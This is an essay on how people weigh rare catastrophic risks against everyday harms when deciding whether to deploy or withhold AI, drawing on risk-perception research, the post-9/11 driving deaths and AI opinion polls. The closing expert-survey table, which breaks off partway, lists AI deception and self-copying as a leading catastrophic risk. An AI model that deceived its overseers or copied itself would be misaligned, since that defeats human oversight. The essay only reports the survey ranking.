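# Dread risk and everyday harm in decisions to deploy or withhold AI

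## How people judge dramatic and everyday risks

A dread risk is a rare event that could kill or harm many people at once and that people fear more than its average yearly toll would suggest. A nuclear accident is the standard example. Everyday harm, such as road deaths and missed diagnoses, is familiar and spread over many people and a long time, so no single event draws attention. The difference matters in deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the same system can reduce everyday harm and create a small chance of disaster.

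A company, hospital or regulator deciding whether to deploy an AI system can make two mistakes. It can withhold a system that would have reduced harm, or deploy one whose rare failures outweigh its benefits. Withholding includes delaying a system, suspending it or limiting who may use it, as well as refusing it outright. Deploying a harmful system is much easier to recognize as a mistake afterwards, because nobody can identify the particular patients an unreleased system would have saved.

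### Expected harm and the tail

The usual way to judge whether deploying or withholding an AI system is the mistake is to compare expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose existing practice in some field kills 100 people a year. An AI system that replaced it would kill 60 in a normal year, but would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that killed 20,000 more. Its expected harm is 60 + 20,000/1,000 = 80 deaths a year, 20 fewer than now, so withholding it is the mistake. If the chance of failure were 1 in 200, the expected harm would be 60 + 20,000/200 = 160 deaths a year, and deploying it would be the mistake. The two options have equal expected harm when the chance is 1 in 500.

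The failure that kills 20,000 is the tail of this example, meaning the rare and very severe outcome at the far end of the range of possibilities. It accounts for a quarter of the expected harm in the safer version and more than half in the other, although almost every year would pass without it. The right decision therefore depends on a probability that people can learn very little about from ordinary years. Expected harm also counts 20,000 deaths in one disaster as equal to 20,000 deaths spread over centuries. Many people reject that equation, and they can do so without misunderstanding the numbers.

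### The psychometric paradigm

Psychologists began to measure perceived risk in the 1970s, when the public feared some technologies far more than death statistics seemed to warrant. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) set the pattern for what became the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate hazards on many qualities and researchers identify the few dimensions that explain how risky the hazards seem. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They rated thirty activities and technologies, including smoking, swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power.

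Some participants put the thirty in order of the risk of dying and others in order of benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if it was not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Last came nine seven-point scales:

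- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

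Averaging the answers gave each hazard nine scores, many of which were correlated. For instance, people tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that can reproduce these correlations, and two were enough for the 1978 data. The first, which the researchers named dread, combined catastrophic potential, certainty of death and gut-level dread. The second, which they named unknown, covered risks that are new, involuntary and delayed, and that neither science nor the people exposed understand well. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the dread dimension also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits, and the unknown dimension also included harm that people cannot observe.

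A follow-up, *Rating the Risks*, compared lay groups with experts on the same thirty hazards. The experts' ratings tracked yearly deaths so closely that the experts seemed to mean little else by "risk". Lay ratings followed yearly deaths only moderately, but the ratings of the League members and a student group could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the raters' own estimates of deaths in a normal and in a disastrous year. These groups were answering a wider question than the experts were, so their ratings weren't wrong answers to the experts' question.

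The pattern held in 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. The participants' ranking of the hazards by risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the same two dimensions appeared, though dread now had more influence. Nuclear power scored 5.97 out of 7 on the scale from chronic to catastrophic and 5.28 on the scale from common to dread, while motor vehicles scored 4.10 and 2.56. But the people who had rated nuclear power as the riskier of the two wanted motor vehicles to become almost eight times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times safer. The 1978 link between a higher risk rating and a stronger wish for reduction was too weak to be significant in 2013. The sample was small, so the individual figures are rough, but a high dread score is clearly not a reliable sign that people want a ban.

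It is also unclear how fear affects people's view of benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024), which applies the psychometric method to AI, describes as a consistent finding that the riskier a technology seems to people, the less useful it seems. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relation across their thirty hazards. Where the relation holds, it makes wrongful withholding more likely, since people who fear a system will also underrate what they lose without it.

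Thirty hazards is a small base for a general theory. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk. About 1,500 people rated how risky each source was, and about 2,400 others rated the sources on the nine classic scales. Together the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk, a strong result for the old method. The results gave less support to the two-dimensional picture. One dimension, close to dread, explained far more than any other, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and poor knowledge among those exposed, which the two-dimensional picture assigns to the unknown dimension, were tied at least as closely to the dominant one.

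Artificial intelligence is among the 1,004 sources, but Hussain and colleagues do not discuss a separate result for it. Their raters finished on October 10, 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's public launch, so later surveys of AI fears are a better guide to current opinion.

A re-test, *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), complicated the structure further. It used surveys of the American public about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always loaded on one factor, and ignorance among the public and among scientists on another. For two of the four subjects, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Part of the disagreement with 1978 may come from the method. The early studies compared the average scores of many hazards, whereas the re-test analysed each disease or vaccine separately and so captured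 how people differ over a single hazard. Many deaths at once, likely death and a gut reaction remain the core of dread under both methods. Control and consent are less settled, which is awkward for AI because much of the argument there is about those two.

### How a danger comes to seem large

Availability, the habit of judging an event as frequent when examples come easily to mind, helps to explain why some hazards frighten people. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounts experiments on 41 causes of death that Sarah Lichtenstein and others published in 1978. In one, the researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll of the other 40 causes. People had the order roughly right, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They judged homicide to be about as frequent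 as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two American newspapers also gave homicide disproportionate coverage, running about three times as many articles on it as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Coverage and judgment matched closely even after the researchers allowed for the true frequencies, but this does not show whether newspapers shape opinion or follow it.

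Probability neglect is a separate error. It means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, review survey work in which feelings about a hazard and its severity consistently predicted how risky people found it overall, while perceived likelihood predicted this less strongly and less reliably. (Their own experiment, with 1,352 people, adds a caution about all such surveys: the overall rating shifted toward the answers on specific points when those questions came first.)

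Nuclear power is the best illustration, though an imperfect one. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The American government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the coming year. The imagined disaster accounted for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk rating and its low yearly death toll. Some respondents may have thought the disaster likely, in which case they were mistaken about its probability rather than neglecting it. The official odds were also open to question, because a review committee concluded that the study had understated its margins of error.

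An accident can also alarm people because of what it seems to show about future danger, apart from the harm it did. Slovic called this the accident's signal value. In his example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation, heavy costs for the industry and wider opposition to nuclear power. A train wreck may kill many people and change little, because people already understand trains. Responding to signal value is not irrational in itself, since a small failure in a new kind of system may be evidence of a large one to come. When an AI fails in a strange way, the hard part is working out how strong that evidence is.

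In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) shifted attention from individuals to society by asking why risks that experts rate as minor often arouse strong public concern and cause large social and economic losses. They argued that news media, officials, campaigners and personal networks all pass on reports of a danger, and that each can strengthen or weaken the message. The early debate over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, fits this account. Scientists themselves raised the remote possibility of contamination and were praised for it. The debate then grew heated, and in the words of one observer in 1978, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". The public eventually turned on those scientists. The weakening of messages matters just as much for everyday harm, which produces few single events to report.

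Fear of dramatic risks can itself cause deaths. Researchers have argued that it did so after September 11, 2001, when some Americans drove instead of flying.

### Reading about a danger and living with it

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who have read or heard about a danger, but those who run a technology learn about it by watching it work day after day. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that learning from experience rather than from a description can reverse people's choices.

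In one experiment, 100 students in Israel chose between simple gambles for small sums of real money. Half of them read the outcomes and the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from hidden odds. They could click for free as often as they liked before making the choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble has an expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Over six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who learned by clicking chose as if rare events were less likely.

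Small samples explain much of this. The students typically clicked about 15 times, or around seven times on each button. If a rare outcome has a 10% chance on each draw, nearly half of people who draw seven times will never see it. Longer experience only partly solves the problem. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, the rare outcome should turn up twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78% of the students encountered the rare event less often than its true odds implied, so they may have reasoned well from what they saw.

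Later experiments confirmed the gap, though they usually found a smaller one. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report a meta-analysis that put it at about 19 percentage points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and at 7 when both options were risky. They extend the finding from gambles to real hazards. Parents who read that a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine can cause seizures may give the danger too much weight. A doctor may give it too little, because at a rate of 2 seizures per 10,000 doses, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one. This is an extrapolation, since doctors have colleagues, journals and duties that students pressing buttons in an experiment do not.

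Experience can instead make people more cautious after a bad event. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones. The effect wears off sooner when people cannot avoid the activity. In one study, young drivers drove more cautiously for about two months after a severe collision, then returned to some of their risky habits.

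A worried public and a complacent operator can therefore make opposite errors about the same AI system. In the example above, suppose the true chance of the great failure is 1 in 1,000 a year. The public reads about the 20,000 possible deaths, or about a small failure that seems to foretell them, and presses for withholding the system, which would lose 20 lives a year on average. Now suppose the chance is 1 in 200, so that deploying the system is the error. The operator still has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without the great failure, while seeing 60 deaths a year where there used to be 100. At 1 in 1,000 the chance of ten such years is 99%, so a decade without the failure is almost as likely when the system should be withheld as when it should be deployed.

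A widely used AI system gathers experience far faster than a doctor does, so failures that affect one user at a time soon show up in its records. But a failure that affects all users at once may have had only a handful of chances to occur. A written warning may not correct the impression of safety this leaves. Hertwig and Wulff find that when people have both a description of a risk and experience of it, experience often has more influence, and that a warning has more effect at the start of a decision than after a run of safe outcomes. An operator who first reads the estimate of 1 in 200 in the tenth year without a failure is less likely to act on it than one who read it before launch.

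## Flying, driving and the deaths after September 11, 2001

The best-known evidence that dread can lead to deaths comes from American roads in the months after September 11, 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners and killed about 3,000 people. Air travel fell sharply. In December 2001 the psychologist David Myers predicted that fear of flying would lead more people to drive and cause about 800 extra traffic deaths in 2002. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, then searched federal accident records for such deaths.

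In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003), published in *American Scientist*, Sivak and Flannagan calculated how much more dangerous driving was than flying. Almost all airline deaths happen around takeoff and landing, so the risk of a flight barely depends on its length. From 1992 through 2001, including the hijackings, about 8 in every 100 million passengers on a nonstop flight with a major American airline died. On rural interstates, the safest roads, drivers died at a rate of 4.4 per billion kilometers. Driving 18 kilometers on these roads was therefore as risky as taking a nonstop flight. Driving 1,157 kilometers, the length of an average flight, was about 65 times as dangerous as flying.

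### Counting the extra deaths

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer proposed that Americans flew less after the attacks, that some of them drove instead, and that more people died on the roads as a result. He compared October through December 2001 with the average for the same months from 1996 through 2000. *Science News* reported in *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* that he found 353 extra road deaths, more than the 266 people killed aboard the four planes.

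*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a full year. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans had driven 0.9% more than a year earlier. In the twelve months from October 2001 they drove about 2.9% more, and in the six months after that the growth dropped to 0.5%. The rise was steepest on rural interstates, where people make many of their long trips. Fatal crashes exceeded the five-year average in all twelve months and then returned to it. Because fatal crashes had already been slightly above average in 2001, Gigerenzer subtracted nine a month, leaving 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people he now counted aboard the planes.

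The timing is the strongest part of his case, since the extra driving and the extra crashes began and ended together. The surplus averaged about 125 crashes a month, but monthly totals in the five earlier years had differed from their average by as much as about 115. A single month's surplus of that size would therefore prove little, though twelve in a row are harder to put down to chance.

Sivak and Flannagan used a different baseline, projecting the last three months of 2001 from the trend in the earlier months of 2000 and 2001. They found 1,018 more deaths than expected, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. But the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) also reports evidence against a simple switch from planes to cars. Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. On rural interstates, where someone driving from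 Boston to Chicago would spend most of the trip, traffic was 4% above expectation and deaths only 1%. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. Sivak and Flannagan suggested that many people had replaced a flight with a family outing by car rather than driving to the same destination.

### Did people who stopped flying drive instead?

Oliver Kuss thought the 2004 paper's design could not answer this question. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, he warned against drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population. Flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but only examining the individual deaths could establish whether the people who died had given up a flight.

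Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, applied significance tests to the same data and found no significant national increase in miles driven or in traffic deaths. Deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents involving an alcohol or drug citation. They attributed these increases to stress, which they argued made people who lived near the attacks drive worse. If they are right, fear still caused deaths, but not necessarily by making people misjudge the risks of flying and driving.

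Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, recount the argument that followed. Su and colleagues pointed out that American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year from 1970 through 2004, which made the growth of late 2001 look ordinary. In 2012 Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles in the last three months of 2001, compared with an average of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose only slightly more in states closer to New York, but much more in states with many highway miles or registered cars per inhabitant, which the two researchers used as measures of the opportunity to drive. Road deaths also rose in the states where driving rose, regardless of their distance from New York.

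That pattern fits a switch from flying to driving better than it fits stress, which should have been worst near the attacks. It does not fully answer Kuss's objection, because the data are still aggregated by state. Another analysis that Ayton and colleagues cite comes closer to individual travelers. It showed that fatal accidents increased more among out-of-state drivers than among local ones.

The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated the switch from flying to driving in *Estimated Impacts of September 11th on US Travel* (2006). The bureau forecast what travel would have been without the attacks and found that total miles driven stayed close to the forecast after September 2001, while air travel took until 2004 to recover. It did detect a small shift from air to road, with highway travel rising by about 0.41% for every 10% drop in air travel.

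By a rough calculation, such a switch could explain about 85 to 200 deaths a quarter. About 10,500 people died on American roads in an average quarter of 2001. In Gigerenzer's mileage figures, driving grew 1.9 percentage points faster in the last three months of the year than before. At the average death rate, that much more driving would kill about 200 people. The lower estimate comes from the bureau's figures, in which air travel ran about 20% below forecast in the months after the attacks. That implies roughly 0.8% more driving and about 85 deaths a quarter. Both estimates are probably too high, since long trips use the safest roads.

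The extra miles therefore cannot account for 1,018 deaths, or even for 353. Worse driving or chance must account for the rest. Some travelers very probably died because they drove instead of flying, but the number in those three months was more likely one or two hundred than a thousand. The popular comparison with the deaths aboard the planes is much less well supported than the claim that people switched to driving.

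### Madrid and London

The pattern was different in Spain after March 11, 2004, when bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), by López-Rousseau, reports that Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, as Gigerenzer's account would predict, but that highway traffic and fatal highway accidents also fell. López-Rousseau suggested that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less prone to alarm and that Spain had less of a car culture. Car ownership figures give the second explanation some support: Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people in 2004, and the United States had 808 in 2001.

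On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus in London killed 52 people. After press reports of a surge in bicycle sales, Ayton and colleagues asked whether Londoners had taken to cycling instead, which killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the underground. For each month or four-week period of the year, they fitted a trend line to earlier years and used it to predict what would have happened without the attacks.

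Underground journeys were 7.1% below prediction from the period of the July 2005 London bombings until the following March. The network was fully running again by August 4, so closed lines can't explain most of the drop. Counts of cyclists on London's main roads were 10.6% above prediction. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were killed or injured, 214 (15.4%) more than predicted. Car casualties did not rise, which is unsurprising because few people drive to work in central London and drivers had to pay to enter it on weekdays.

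The excess of 214 casualties was only moderately significant, and most were injuries, so the figure is not comparable with Gigerenzer's death tolls. The trend lines had also slightly underpredicted cycling casualties before the bombings. Ayton and colleagues concede that they cannot prove anyone switched from the underground to cycling. But the London case avoids one complication. Some Americans may have stopped flying because new airport security checks caused queues, whereas London added no checks that made its trains less convenient.

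### Is it a bias to fear mass deaths more?

Gigerenzer treats the switch to driving as a mistake that better information could prevent. One reply is that he has the benefit of hindsight, and that caution may have been justified at the time because the attacks might have been the first of many. Ayton and colleagues raise this point themselves, noting that a man tried and failed to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11, and that within two weeks of the London attacks, bombers tried and failed to repeat them.

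Sivak and Flannagan calculated that hijackings on the scale of September 11 would have to occur 120 times in ten years, or about once a month, for flying to become as dangerous as driving the same distance. A traveler in October 2001 could reasonably have expected more attacks, even several a year, and still have been safer flying.

A more ambitious defense of dread is to accept the death counts but deny that equal numbers of deaths are equally bad. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that a disaster shrinks a population more over time than a gradual harm that kills the same number, because the children its victims would have had are missing sooner. They call the stronger fear of disasters "ecologically rational", meaning suited to the environment in which people live.

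Bodemer and colleagues' simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups: children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. At every time step each group moves up one place, the elderly die, and each young adult has one child, so the population stays at 40. If a disaster kills five young adults at the first step, the population drops to 35, then to 30 because five children are never born, and it stays there. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of the first five steps, the population also ends at 30, but only reaches it at the sixth step. Adding up the people alive at each of the six steps gives 185 after the disaster and 205 with the disease. Bodemer and colleagues count the difference of 20 as the additional loss from dread risk.

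The size of that difference depends on when the disaster happens. The table applies the same rules to disasters at the first and fifth steps.

| Step | Five die at step 1 | One dies at each of steps 1 to 5 | Five die at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 185 | 205 | 225 |

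A disaster at the end of the period causes a loss 20 smaller than the disease does, exactly reversing the result, and a disaster at the third step causes the same loss as the disease. In this example the extra loss comes entirely from deaths happening earlier, not from their happening together. Bodemer and colleagues also ran larger simulations, and in all of them the disaster struck just as the gradual harm began. A real disaster could as easily come late in a decade of road deaths as early in it.

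The victims' age also matters. The first set of simulations followed 160 people and compared the sudden death of half an age group with the same number of deaths spread over ten years. Sudden deaths did more damage than gradual ones when the victims were children or young adults. When the victims were older, the gap was smaller, shrank with time and sometimes reversed. A second set used the American population of 2010 and a disaster that killed a fifth of an age group. In that set, the disaster did more damage than gradual deaths at every age, especially among the young.

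Bodemer and colleagues add that pandemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents are more likely to kill young people than diabetes, cancer or heart attacks are. If so, a plain count of deaths understates the harm of those disasters. This is a good reason to count lost years of life, and it applies equally to gradual harms that kill the young, such as road accidents, which Bodemer and colleagues class as a continuous risk and which kill many young people.

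In *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (2025), the biologists McNamara, Dall and Houston drop population size as the measure and ask which attitude to risk natural selection would favor. They imagine a gene that influences how its carriers respond to danger. If the carriers die independently, the losses average out. If a storm kills a share p of them at once, the damage multiplies through later generations, much as one huge loss hurts an investor more than several small ones with the same total. Selection should therefore make people treat the shared danger as worse than its death rate by a factor of −ln(1 − p)/p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor is about 1.5 when a catastrophe kills 60% of the carriers and 1.005, almost no inflation, when it kills 1%.

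This is a better argument than the one from population size, because it depends on deaths happening together, but it gives little support to the travelers who drove instead of flying in 2001. McNamara and colleagues also model a choice between car and plane in which a crash kills every carrier who flies that day, an assumption that strongly favors dread. The best strategy in their model is to fly on a share of trips equal to 1 − λ/μ, where λ is the chance of dying by plane and μ the chance of dying by car. If driving is 65 times as dangerous, that share is about 98%. They conclude that avoiding planes today makes no evolutionary sense unless a person travels with a large proportion of their close relatives.

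Extra fear of mass deaths can therefore be sound when a disaster threatens much of a group. Neither a plane crash nor an attack that kills thousands in a country of hundreds of millions comes close to that, but an engineered pandemic might. The size of the worst outcome relative to the population matters, and dread is a poor measure of it.

### When avoiding one risk leads to another

Researchers call the move from one danger to another "risk substitution". The three attacks suggest that the harm it does depends less on how frightened people are than on what they do instead. Some Americans, who had cars and long highways, drove. Some Londoners apparently cycled. In Madrid, people took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Even in the United States, driving did not replace most of the lost air travel. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' figures imply about one extra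 vehicle mile for every six passenger miles not flown.

Institutions can cause the same switch without anyone being afraid. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that the delays and costs of new airport security caused 500 or more additional road deaths a year by leading short-haul passengers to drive instead. Ayton and colleagues mention a British example, in which the rail regulator imposed speed limits after a fatal train crash at Hatfield in October 2000. The limits caused long delays, which some critics blamed for sending passengers onto the more dangerous roads. In both cases officials were responding to a real danger, but the road deaths fell outside the system they were trying to make safe.

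Withholding an AI system raises the same problem, which is often harder to avoid. A frightened passenger can stay at home, but patients still need diagnoses when a hospital suspends a diagnostic system, so a doctor or an older tool has to do all of its work. The system's expected harm therefore has to be compared with that of its replacement. Withholding does much less harm if users would go without and be no worse off, as many Spanish train passengers seem to have done.

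Gigerenzer proposed telling the public the facts, for instance that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as one nonstop flight. He admitted that this would not change everyone's behavior, and none of these studies tested whether it has any effect. It would also do nothing about drivers made dangerous by stress. Sivak and Flannagan's break-even calculation is more useful to an institution because it allows for the catastrophe and works out how often it would have to happen to change the decision. For airliners, that rate was so far above anything plausible that nobody needed a precise forecast of terrorism. For a new AI system, the break-even rate may fall well within the range that experts consider possible. The calculation would then identify the number in dispute but would not settle the decision.

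## What the public and experts fear most from AI

After September 11, 2001, Americans paid more attention to hijackings than to road accidents. Critics often assume that the debate about AI is skewed towards catastrophe in the same way. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* lists this complaint with similar ones from the American press. If the critics are right, institutions may restrict AI systems over remote dangers while doing little about the bias, fraud and job losses that AI already causes.

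### Do stories about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this "distraction hypothesis" on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their subject would differ between groups.

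Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

People in the third experiment thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than catastrophic ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Reading about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the results, treats fears about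 AI as adding to one another. The results don't fully support this, because the rise in the capability rating for immediate harms was smaller in the third experiment and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

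Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic and immediate risks about equally. On a scale that stops at ten, they could not rate one outcome a thousand times worse than another, so multiplying these ratings by probabilities would not give expected harm.

A survey experiment cannot show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants can rate every risk eight out of ten, but a legislature that spends a week on bioweapons has a week less for discrimination. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The policy record from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a month later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, though the organisers argued that other international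 bodies were already handling present harms.

### What the polls measure

How much Americans seem to fear an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30, 2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is a low bar, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Either answer could refer to a catastrophe, so the question doesn't separate dread risk from everyday harm.

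Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that used a stricter question and also covered priorities. Of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of the sample placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so by subtraction about 2% thought it likely and put AI on the list. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among everyone else.

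When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, they most often mention everyday harms. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, voters most often raised job losses, followed by misinformation. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which covers technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

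Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Fear that AI will end humanity has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

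Worry about AI also doesn't seem to distract people from familiar dangers. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 respondents to an earlier Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. Some of this may reflect a habit of rating every problem as serious, but distraction would have produced the opposite pattern.

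These polls suggest that fear of an AI catastrophe is widespread but has little effect on people's priorities. They also suggest that the public is wary of deployment. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Because 53% also expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, the demand for restraint may come as much from worries about jobs and misinformation as from fear of extinction. A disaster could quickly change these priorities. Jain and colleagues expect opinion to shift once a theoretical danger becomes real, as the idea of signal value would predict.

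### Voters and experts compared

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 large-scale risks, ranging from biased algorithms and financial instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each risk separately, which shows where the groups disagree.

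Voters rated AI risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. The gap was especially wide for deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. But the two groups had similar views of how the risks compare. Both judged existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging if they happened.

Respondents rated the worst outcomes as the least likely. This is some evidence against probability neglect, because people who ignored probability entirely would have no reason to do so. The survey does not show whether respondents consider both severity and likelihood when deciding what to restrict.

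Voters also preferred slower AI development than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not say whether voters were too alarmed or experts too complacent, since experts may have reasons to play down risks that their own work creates. The experts were researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and only 120 of the 8,000 the team emailed took part.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts who judged 71 possible developments. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, although they thought the developments were more likely to happen. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments, so better information about probabilities would not remove the whole disagreement.

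### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

Specialists in AI risk, a different group from machine learning researchers, are worried. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of these specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

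The list contained 24 risks. Experts rated severity only for risks in fields they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy.

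In a separate question, everyone on the panel saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. The table gives both results for the five risks with the highest severity, assuming that governments and companies continue their existing practices.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who picked it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
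| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
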